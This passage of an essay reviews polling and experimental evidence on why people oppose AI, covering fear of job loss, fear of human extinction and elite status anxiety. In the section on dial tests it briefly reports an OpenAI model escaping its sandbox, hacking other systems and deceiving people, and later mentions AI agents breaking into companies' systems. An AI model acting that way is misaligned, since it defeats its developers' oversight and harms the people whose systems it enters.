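Zhang's result is also weak evidence about opposition to technology, because retraining and trade barriers do not slow automation. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) asked about both compensation for people who lose out and "protectionist" measures that prevent the technological change itself. When they gave people in Spain information about the risks of new technology, support for slowing the technology rose, but support for compensation did not. People who were already concerned about technology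 were also more likely to want it slowed.

This is probably the best experimental evidence that worry about work can drive opposition in the strict sense. But most of the workers thought that new technology at work had good effects, and few wanted to slow it. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Technological risk and policy preferences* also reports in its summary that people whose jobs were most at risk by objective measures were no more likely than others to want the technology slowed or to want redistribution. What mattered was how concerned people felt, which had little to do with how easily a machine could replace them.

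The evidence on redistribution is mixed. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh told a representative sample of American workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs to automation. This changed the levels of taxation and government handouts the workers preferred. It is unclear why they found an effect and Zhang did not, since some of Zhang's respondents also received information about their own jobs.

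Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed people in the United States and Germany and gave some of them scientific findings on how automation was likely to affect the labor market. The findings made people less worried. Their effect on policy demands went in opposite directions for different groups, depending on what people had believed beforehand. The average result of an experiment could therefore show no change even when many people have changed their minds.

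### Experiments with generative AI

Most of that work concerned robots and automation in general. In March 2024, Zhang and Anil Menon, of the University of California, Merced, ran a similar experiment on advanced AI, described in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three forecasts, in which "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Taken together, the forecasts made people more concerned about technological unemployment but did not change their support for a basic income, retraining or limits on automation.

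So a warning about AI and jobs did not produce even the demand for restrictions that Gallego and colleagues had found in Spain. Oddly, only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. People worried about their own pay should find 2026 much more alarming, since many of the respondents will have retired by 2060. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found the distant date more credible. If they are right, the experiment partly failed to frighten people, so we can learn less from it about what people want when they fear losing their jobs.

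Haslberger and colleagues let people use the technology instead of telling them about it. In July 2023, they recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom who had ChatGPT accounts, though only 30% used it at least weekly. All of them did three office-style tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complicated passage. The researchers encouraged 504 participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

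Using ChatGPT did not, on average, make people more afraid for their own jobs. It made them 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to think AI was beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. It also made them more supportive of government-funded training and, less certainly, of guaranteed jobs and unemployment benefits. Support for helping workers rose as support for restricting AI fell, which is a good reason not to count enthusiasm for retraining in a poll as evidence that people want AI slowed.

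The researchers think the ChatGPT users expected to gain personally but became more aware that others might lose. This would explain why they wanted more help for workers without feeling more at risk. A simpler explanation for the increase in support for training is that people who have just found a tool useful may want lessons in it. The increase came entirely from men, and the experiment does not show which of them were thinking of other people.

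The study also dates from an early stage of AI adoption. Haslberger says in the University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* that fear for one's own job may rise as companies use AI more widely and it becomes clearer who wins and who loses. No experiment of this kind takes anyone's job away, whereas the Swing rioters were reacting to a winter without work. Haslberger and colleagues cite earlier research in which information often failed to change behavior even where real exposure to technology did.

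### How much people have lost so far

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but the layoffs attributed to it so far amount to a small share of employment. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reports a Pew poll, published in August 2026, in which 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, and the total is a little over 0.1% of the roughly 160 million US jobs.

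Goldman's count could be too low or too high. It includes only cuts that a company announced and blamed on AI, so it leaves out vacancies that employers never advertised and teams that shrank as people left. In June, the bank used a model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries. But companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI runs on, has called AI an easy excuse for layoffs. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026 and for only 1,265 in October. AI's real effect on employment probably did not fall by 97% in those five months.

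Neither a weak month for hiring nor low unemployment is good evidence of whether AI is destroying jobs. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4.0% because people stopped looking for work (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The labor force shrank by about 178,000 that month and by 1 million over the year. Economists quoted by Lichtenberg (2026, *'Welcome to the new zero'*) think the country may now need almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady.

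The losses are easier to see in particular occupations. Goldman finds weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. In August it described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", but according to Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, it reported in a late October memo that they were spreading to finance, telecommunications and administrative services. Young people seem to have lost the most. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, reports that Stanford researchers found employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been.

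Opposition to AI doesn't seem to rise and fall with layoffs, as it should if layoffs were driving it directly. The share of Americans who say AI is moving too fast hardly changed between February and late September 2026, although the record month for AI-related job cuts fell in between. Polls that far apart could have missed a brief jump in early summer, but nothing suggests a lasting one.

AI has also created jobs, mostly in construction. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022. These jobs end when the buildings are finished, and they do little for laid-off graphic designers. Still, data centers are the most visible source of AI jobs, and they also draw the strongest opposition from Americans. Some of that opposition is about electricity bills, so concern about employment cannot fully explain it.

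### Is the fear out of proportion?

Three and a half years of small job losses don't show that people are irrational to fear mass losses, because Pew asked about the next 20 years. Professional forecasters expect more losses too. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a projection by the bank's economist Joseph Briggs. One in 11 American workers is around 15 million people, or some 70 times the layoffs counted so far. Briggs also finds that companies have historically held off on automation layoffs until downturns. If he is right, we should expect few such layoffs before the next recession, however large the eventual losses.

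People can also expect to lose from AI because of what earlier technologies did. In The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily says that many Americans doubt they will be among the winners because of "the history of technology over the last 20 years". Economic history gives them some support. Carvalho cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, whose survey of a thousand years of technology found that whether progress makes most people richer depends on workers' bargaining power and on whether machines replace workers or make them more useful. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that Goldman's researchers see the same lasting damage to displaced workers as in technology shocks of the past 40 years. Displaced workers take about five weeks longer to find a job,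 and those aged 35 and over are hit hardest.

The history of automation, however, supports a narrower fear than the one most Americans report. Earlier waves ruined particular trades and towns without leaving a permanent shortage of work. This gives people reason to worry about being among the losers. To expect fewer jobs overall, they have to believe that AI will be different. Carvalho argues that when machines took over physical tasks, people moved into work that required more thinking, but AI automates the thinking, so there may be no higher-skilled work for them to move into. This argument is plausible and gets stronger as AI systems improve, but it is a prediction about AI, and the last 20 years of technology are not evidence for it.

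### Whose losses people have in mind

Far more people expect AI to harm workers in general than expect it to harm them personally. The Phoenix Center's *Substance or Spectacle?*, which analyzed an earlier Pew survey, found that nearly three in four American workers were concerned about AI's effect on workers generally, but only about a quarter were also concerned about its effect on themselves. Arntz and colleagues also found that about a quarter of their American and German respondents were concerned about their own prospects, while a majority saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment overall.

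Carvalho cites Pew figures from 2023 in which 62% expected AI to have a major impact on the workforce within 20 years, but only 28% expected a major impact on their own job. Most worried people may be thinking of others, or they may be overconfident about themselves. Carvalho suspects wishful thinking. Both expectations could be right if the changes are concentrated enough. But if many people are underestimating the risk to their own jobs, fear of losing them could grow quickly once layoffs reach them, and the motive behind opposition could change even if its level stayed the same.

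Age helps separate self-interest from wider concern about AI's effects. People over 65 have mostly finished their careers, so they have little reason to fear for their own jobs. Yet in Pew's 2026 poll they were only slightly less likely than younger people to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Among adults under 30, 73% expected this. Similar shares of Americans at every income level also worry about rising inequality, although the rich should expect to gain from it. Some of this concern may be indirect self-interest. Retired people may worry about their grandchildren's jobs, and Haslberger and colleagues cite research in which rich people in very unequal regions supported more redistribution because they feared crime.

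Many people who do not expect to lose their own job still seem to worry about their family's income. *The Violent AI Backlash* (IntelligentHQ, 2026) reports that 56% of Americans earning under $50,000 a year fear that AI will replace jobs their families depend on. In the Reuters poll a few weeks later, 53% of all adults worried about someone in their household. The questions differ, but lower earners don't seem to worry much more than everyone else, even though they have the least to fall back on.

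The National Memo's *Why Do Americans Fear The Advent Of AI* argues that Americans are unusually afraid of AI because they work without much of a safety net. This applies the insurance theory to whole countries, and predicts that people should be calmer where the state supports those who lose their jobs. But in Pew's 2025 survey, Italians and Australians, whose public health insurance does not depend on a job, were about as likely as Americans to be mainly concerned about AI.

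Some people may value work for more than the income that insurance could replace. *What is Work For?* (2026) analyzed answers from about 5,700 people in four countries and measured exposure to AI in two ways, by how likely people thought they were to lose their own job and by how much harm they expected to jobs in their industry. When exposure was measured by expected harm to the industry, people who value work for its own sake judged AI's political effects more negatively in all four countries. This is a correlation, and a negative view of AI's political effects is not the same as wanting AI slowed. Still, it suggests that people can mind what happens to their line of work, apart from any effect on their pay.

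Researchers have tested concern about ownership and power much less than concern about jobs. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay on the economic future that AI companies describe, imagines an economy that grows quickly while jobs disappear and a small group becomes extremely rich. Employers and workers tend to lose together in an ordinary recession, but in this economy people would lose their jobs while watching others profit from the same change. Even those with secure jobs might object to how much power the winners had gained. A researcher could test this with a survey that describes the same AI system, with the same effect on jobs, to everyone, but tells a random half that three companies own it and the other half that the public does. If support for a slowdown were much higher in the first group, job losses could not explain the difference.

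## Do people oppose AI because they fear human extinction?

If fear of extinction drives much of the opposition to advanced AI, no bargain over pay or ownership will end that opposition. When Quinnipiac University asked Americans directly, in a poll published on 30 September 2026, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. But hardly anyone mentions AI when pollsters ask an open question about the country's problems.

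### How many Americans are afraid

Two weeks earlier, the polling firm Public First had asked 2,064 American adults, for *Politico*, about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Of these, 17% called this "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one (Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Another 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

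The 73% combines people who were "very" concerned with people who were "somewhat" concerned. If we separate the strong answers from the mild ones, these figures agree much better with the Ipsos poll of October 2026, in which only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

| Poll | Strong fear | Milder fear | Little or no fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | 38% (very concerned) | 35% (somewhat concerned) | 25% |
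| Politico, September 2026 | 37% (almost certain or significant risk) | 26% (moderate risk) | 22% |

The 33% in the Ipsos poll should be compared with the two strong answers, and it is close to both. People can also be concerned about something without thinking it likely. Most homeowners are concerned enough about fire to buy insurance, but few would say their house is at high risk of burning down. So the polls are compatible. Roughly a third of Americans seriously fear that AI could end humanity, another quarter to a third fear it more mildly, and about a quarter have little or no fear.

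The 17% who chose "almost certain" are harder to interpret. Someone can be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity without expecting that it will. Public First ran the poll online, and if it used an opt-in panel, some respondents may also have clicked an extreme answer without much thought.

Many of those who fear for human survival may be thinking mainly of what other people will do with AI. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) harming it. Fear of misuse can still be fear of extinction, since somebody could use AI to design a pandemic virus, but it suggests different remedies. A government could restrict access to the most capable models, or guard them better against theft, while letting development continue. These measures would not help much against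 a system that escapes its developers' control. The 52% probably don't dismiss this danger, because CBS News found the same month that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

Distrust of AI companies may also be part of the fear. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. In the Politico poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction genuinely believe it, and only 26% thought the warnings were marketing. These views are compatible. If you think a company's leaders are building a product that they believe could kill everyone, you have a good reason not to trust them.

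### What people say without a prompt

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 1% or less named computers or technology in every month from April to September 2026. This category may miss people who worry about AI's effects on employment, since they might just answer "jobs". It should miss fewer people who mainly fear extinction by AI, because that fear has no other obvious category.

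AI also has low salience outside the United States. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The paper also reports that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through three years of prominent warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots.

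Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilize the public against AI risks, blame human psychology. They argue that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. One objection is that the 1983 television film *The Day After* made many people care about nuclear war, which is just as deadly. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that the film's viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many could remember the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

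A simpler explanation is that people think the danger is a long way off. Someone can sincerely fear something they expect in 40 years and still vote based on this year's prices. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey found that few Americans expected AI with expert-level abilities to lead quickly to superhuman AI.

### Fear and policy views

Much of the support for regulating AI does not depend on fear of extinction. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed this. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 13% must have supported the standards without that concern, which is nearly half of the 27% who were unconcerned or gave no answer.

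Serious fear doesn't always lead people to want AI development stopped either. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% said companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% preferred to slow development. Even if everyone who wanted to stop was very concerned about human survival, about a fifth of the very concerned would still have chosen something else. Some of them may think a stop is impossible to enforce, or fear that China would keep developing AI.

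The Express Tribune reports that 48% of respondents in the Politico poll thought AI was already "good enough" and wanted a pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because of the possible benefits. This wording makes it hard to attribute support for the pause to fear of extinction, since someone could choose it because they see no need for better AI.

Differences between voters also suggest that fear of extinction is not the only motive. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. A pause was supported by 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters. Even if seeing such a risk turned every opponent of a pause into a supporter, the ten-point difference in fear would explain only ten points of the 14-point difference in support. Harris voters might be more intensely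 afraid, which this calculation ignores, but Landymore reports that the two groups were equally likely to call the destruction of humanity almost certain. At least part of the gap therefore probably comes from something else, such as general attitudes to regulation or loyalty to a president who opposes a slowdown.

People also want the government to protect jobs about as much as they want it to keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure human control of AI, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Respondents could rate every aim as very important, so the poll does not show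 whether they would put jobs or human control first.

None of these polls can separate the effect of fear from that of a general dislike of AI. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (2023) notes that people's support for a pause was associated with their views on whether AI would do more good than harm.

### Do warnings of extinction change beliefs?

Some critics argue that warning of a distant catastrophe such as extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as reproducing biases or spreading misinformation, and that this suits the companies responsible. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such warnings distract people. Their three online experiments, the largest on extinction warnings, had 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024,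 had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read about AI's existential threats, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to read nothing. Each reading group saw five news headlines with their opening lines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

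The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, or about 6% to 7% of the scale's range. The effect was modest, but participants read only five headlines, and many had presumably read similar ones before.

The experiments found little evidence that reading about existential threats distracts people from AI's immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read about existential threats rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points. The third experiment found a rise of 0.12 points, but this could be chance, because the researchers had preregistered 69 hypotheses and with that many tests a few will look significant by luck. The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, where the rated impact of immediate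 harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment found no such fall.

The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites this study in arguing that one worry about AI tends to reinforce another. The experiments support the weaker claim that warnings of extinction do not reduce other worries. The evidence that such warnings increase other worries comes mostly from the first experiment. Another version of the distraction argument is that extinction could displace other harms from the agenda, because newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. These experiments cannot test that version, since the displacement could happen even if no reader worries less about the other harms.

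Participants rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones, but roughly equal in impact. The equal impact ratings are surprising, because a disaster that ended humanity would be far worse than any amount of misinformation. Either most people had already rated immediate harms near the top of the scale, leaving little room above them, or they did not take the catastrophe literally. If many people did not take it literally, polls on extinction may partly measure a general sense that AI is dangerous.

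Longer exposure to the arguments also shifts beliefs, at least for people who choose to listen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, a co-author of the book, spoke for about 13 minutes, responded to Kestin's questions and counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

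Most of the audience (61%) did not change their estimate. Among 15 people who had heard little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered it and none raised it. The audience was already far more worried than the general public, there was no comparison group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. Still, if people generally reject talk of their own deaths, as Trippenbach and colleagues suggest, the newcomers should not have moved so consistently towards the speaker's view.

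### Which messages might lead to action

People who believe a warning about AI may still not want a pause. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about signing a petition and supporting AI governance, but their published results focus on beliefs about risk. More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,200 Americans read warnings of AI catastrophe in different emotional tones. The fearful version raised perceived risk the most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. The hopeful version increased support for regulation the most, partly because it made people more confident that regulation would work. So an extinction warning can change policy views, at least right after people read it, but which policy gains the most support may depend on whether the message suggests that catastrophe can be avoided.

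To find out what would make people sign a petition or contact their representative, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

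This method ranks messages against each other, so the last-placed message might still persuade people. There was no control group that saw no message, and participants weren't asked to sign anything. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to talk about a theme. A single message about an AI therapist sharply lowered the average for mental health, and a badly written message about extinction could have done the same to the average for that theme.

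The result still counts against the view that fear of extinction is the main driver of opposition, because people who strongly feared it would presumably find warnings about it compelling. But it doesn't clearly favor the distributional explanation. People in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely saw losing one as political and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Harm to children, which ranked second among the themes, doesn't fit any of the three usual explanations.

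Warnings about extinction may work better at the end of a longer argument. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran "dial tests", in which focus group members turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one order of topics worked for men and women, both liberal and conservative. It begins with current problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then turns to an OpenAI model that escaped its "sandbox" (a sealed-off testing environment), hacked others and engaged in deception, and ends with future catastrophes. The middle step could help listeners connect today's chatbots with an imagined disaster by giving them a real event. Focus groups are too small to show how common these reactions are, and the tests were about support for safety guardrails, which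 are much easier to agree to than a pause.

### Why some people rejected the warning in 2023

The reasons people give for rejecting a warning can also help show how seriously the public has considered it. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while 26% disagreed. It then put the statement to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. In that sample, 31.2% disagreed.

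Of these people, 36% disagreed because they thought other problems mattered more, which was the most common reason. Many objected to the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. One wrote that AI is "not nuclear war bad". Rethink Priorities points out that such people might still support action to reduce the risk. Younger people were more likely than older ones to say that other problems mattered more (43.3% against 27.8%), and climate change came up often.

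Only 23.4% of those who disagreed said outright that AI would not cause extinction, while 21.6% said that it was not a threat yet. One of the latter complained that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not take dictation reliably. Another 8.8% thought that people would keep AI under control. One of them argued that companies could clearly control their systems because chatbots filtered out illegal content. Only 2.9% dismissed the idea as science fiction.

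Much of the disagreement was about the state of the technology in 2023, so new evidence could in principle change people's minds. Anyone who rejected the warning because they thought AI was too weak, or that its developers had it under control, had a reason to reconsider by the autumn of 2026.

### Did opinion change in 2026?

By then the public had heard about AI agents breaking into other companies' systems. In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the top American AI companies to slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea.

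General attitudes to AI barely moved. Quinnipiac University asked Americans in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm or more good in their daily lives. The share answering "more harm" went from 55% to 53%, a change small enough to be chance, and "more good" stayed at 34%. The share who thought AI was developing too quickly also hardly changed between February and September. The larger shift, which Quinnipiac and Gallup both recorded, came before the September warnings.

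However, a person can become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to do more harm in daily life. To measure a change in that fear, a pollster would have to repeat a question about extinction, and the available polls asked different ones. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction. Quinnipiac's 73% is higher, but that doesn't show that fear has risen. Quinnipiac asked whether AI could *potentially threaten* human survival, which is easier to agree with.

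Differences in question wording can shift results within a single year by nearly as much as the apparent 30-point rise over three years. In 2023, 59% of the Rethink Priorities sample agreed with the extinction statement, as did 70% of voters in another YouGov poll, which Kestin and Soares cite. Including the 43%, that year's results span 27 points. Someone can want a risk reduced without being personally worried about it, so polls that ask different questions are a poor basis for claiming a trend. For polls on loss of control, Trippenbach and colleagues report that concern held steady at around 60% up to 2025.

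A better test would be to repeat an April 2023 survey in which Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults about the risk of extinction within 10 years and within 50 years. Asking a similar sample the same questions now would show whether the fear has grown and whether people think the danger is closer.

Support for a pause has not obviously grown either. About 60% backed a six-month pause in 2023, 67% backed Verasight's conditional pause in 2025, and 48% chose a pause in the Politico poll of September 2026. The last figure is probably lower because the question also mentioned AI's benefits, so it is not evidence of a decline. But these polls show no surge of support for stopping AI after the warnings of 2026.

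### Are the answers too shallow to guide policy?

Jain, who directs political data for the magazine *The Argument*, thinks it is too early to know how the public's views on AI will affect politics. The magazine's editor, Jerusalem Demsas, said people were forming their opinions in real time, so "nothing is stable or stagnant". Two findings support this view. A quarter of voters think extinction is likely but do not rank AI among their top issues, and, oddly, people rate the impact of a catastrophe no higher than that of bias or misinformation.

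Jain compares AI with abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, polls showed that Americans opposed the change, but not how strongly they would react once it happened. An AI disaster could similarly give electoral weight to a fear that had looked shallow for years. But a fear that never affects elections can look just as shallow, so the comparison tells us little about whether this fear will become politically powerful.

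However, if people were inventing their answers on the spot, the totals should vary more from poll to poll. Different pollsters, using different questions, put the share of Americans who strongly fear extinction at between 33% and 38%. Totals can stay steady while individuals change their minds in both directions, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's repeat interviews suggest that many do. But a government deciding whether a policy has public support mostly needs to know the total.

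Polls are a better guide to policy on safety standards than on halting AI. Support for independent safety standards looks solid, because respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll backed them by 86% to 9% even when told that the standards might slow AI development. Support for stopping or pausing AI ranges from 30% to 67% depending on the conditions and alternatives in the question, so a politician could find a poll to justify almost any position on it. Voters who rarely think about AI are also unlikely to punish a politician for taking a position they disagree with. As Trippenbach and colleagues note, elites and institutions largely determine policy on issues that get little public attention, which makes their motives matter out of proportion to their numbers.

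## Do elites oppose AI because it threatens their status?

Elites who oppose AI may be protecting their status, the respect others give them for their skills or position. *The PMC isn't going to enjoy its looming status downgrade*, a newsletter essay about the "professional-managerial class", describes the feeling of losing status as "we are no longer unquestionably on top". This feeling can cause resentment even among people whose material conditions have hardly changed.

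Money can't fully make up for lost status. A government could in principle pay everyone who loses income to AI, but it can't give everyone a high rank, because ranking high requires others to rank lower. People who oppose AI to protect their status therefore probably care a great deal about who gets credit for discoveries and which qualifications still impress people.

### The case that critics are rationalizing

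In a 2026 essay, Kumar, Themelis and other faculty and students at Boston University set out the status explanation for opposition to AI among "intellectuals, creatives, and other cultural elites on the left". These elites have had a near-monopoly on knowledge and skills that take years to acquire, the essay argues, and AI may make both cheap and abundant. That threatens their professional identity and rank, and for some, their income. They therefore feel a strong need to condemn AI, and become less choosy about the arguments they accept. Other writers gain attention by supplying the arguments these elites want to hear, in what the philosopher Dan Williams calls a "marketplace of rationalizations".

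Opposition then spreads to professionals whom AI doesn't threaten. Some reasonably defer to the judgment of people they respect. Others find that criticizing AI raises their standing by showing moral seriousness and solidarity, and that criticizing it more loudly than their colleagues do raises it further.

There is some evidence that AI makes scarce skills less scarce. *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026) describes a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% overall and by around 30% among less experienced and less skilled agents. With the assistant, agents two months into the job matched those with six months' experience. In a separate randomized experiment, access to AI closed about three-quarters of the productivity gap between more and less educated workers.

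However, AI could have the opposite effect on elites, whose expertise is not comparable to six months at a help desk. An essay in UnHerd explains this with the economists' distinction between complements and substitutes. If AI complements intelligence, the cleverest people benefit most and pull further ahead, but if it substitutes for intelligence, being clever is worth less. The status explanation predicts opposition only in the second case, so a biologist who makes better discoveries with AI than anyone else should welcome it.

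The claim that threatened professionals accept weak arguments also has indirect support. The sociologist Musa al-Gharbi, in *Smart People Are Especially Prone to Tribalism, Dogmatism and Virtue Signaling*, reviews research in which highly educated people were less likely than most others to revise their beliefs in response to contrary evidence, and better at finding fault with evidence they disliked. None of this research is about AI, and al-Gharbi's list of susceptible professions includes science and technology, so the research gives as much reason to distrust AI enthusiasts as critics. Kumar and colleagues agree that AI executives have been taken in by their own hype.

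Their most specific evidence is that critics seem to hold AI to standards they don't apply elsewhere. Critics often say that using a chatbot damages the environment, but by the essay's figures a year of heavy use emits about 11 kg of carbon dioxide, compared with the average American's total of 14 tonnes. Data centers existed for decades before they became a prominent environmental concern. Creative people who used to celebrate remixing and file-sharing now call it theft when a company trains a model on their work.

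These inconsistencies are suggestive, but they have other explanations. The people who celebrated file-sharing may not be the people who now complain of theft. Kumar and colleagues themselves mention Metallica, a band that opposed file-sharing. A person can also consistently forgive a teenager for copying a song and object when a very large company copies millions of books. As for the environment, most Americans oppose a data center in their own area, and the great majority have no professional prestige at stake, so a weak argument can be popular without status anxiety. The essay also has no survey or experiment showing that the critics who feel most threatened are the ones who accept the weakest arguments.

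Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a bad motive does not refute an argument. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. They also admit that intellectuals are experts on the institutions that AI may be damaging. They quote the psychologist Paul Bloom's remark that asking academics about ChatGPT is like asking taxi drivers about Uber. Taxi drivers are biased about Uber, but they know things about driving strangers around a city at night that passengers don't. Kumar and colleagues reject several of the arguments they examine but take others seriously, including the risks of mass unemployment, of unchecked power for those who control AI, and of human extinction. They allow that the arguments may turn out, on balance, to favor opposing AI development.

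### Surplus graduates and a class that is rich twice over

Kumar and colleagues describe people who already have status. Turchin, who studies the causes of political instability, is more worried about people who expected to get it and didn't. In Turchin's theory, a society becomes unstable when it educates far more people for elite positions than it can place in them. Poverty alone seldom produces a revolution, because poor people need organizers. Frustrated graduates have the skills and connections to fill that role and become "counter-elites".

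Turchin's main example is American lawyers, whose numbers rose from 1.5 per 1,000 people in 1970 to 4 per 1,000 in 2010. About a quarter of their reported starting salaries are near $190,000, about half are near $60,000, and almost none are in between. Many of those earning near $60,000 owe $160,000 or more for law school. Turchin cites an early Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work, which would leave even more lawyers without the careers they trained for.

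This is a theory of rebellion against governments, and it isn't clear that it predicts opposition to AI. An unemployed law graduate could blame AI companies, but could just as easily blame law schools or the party in power. If the theory applies to AI, young graduates should be angrier about it than established professionals. Young Americans are more pessimistic about AI than older ones, but the distributional explanation predicts that too, because a graduate with no career has lost income as well as rank.

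The economist Branko Milanović and the historian Nils Gilman focus on people at the top. *The End Of Upward Mobility* (Milanović and Gilman, 2026) begins with James Burnham, who predicted in 1941 that salaried managers would displace the owners of capital. Instead the managers became owners. Milanović calls such people "homoploutic", meaning equally rich from work and from capital. They are in the top tenth of Americans by earnings from work, by income from capital and by total income. About 30% of the top tenth by total income qualify, or 3% of the population, and the share has grown since the early 1980s. In Mexico, where well-paid doctors and lawyers seldom own much capital, it is below 1%.

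Milanović and Gilman expect AI to break up this combination. According to the summary printed with the Italian translation of their essay, *La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale* (Milanović and Gilman, 2026), the same people have held the best jobs and much of the financial income for the past forty years, but this arrangement is coming to an end. Their prediction is more a scenario than a finding. *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI* (Milanovic, 2026) traces the essay partly to an earlier sketch of a dystopian society that some people fear.

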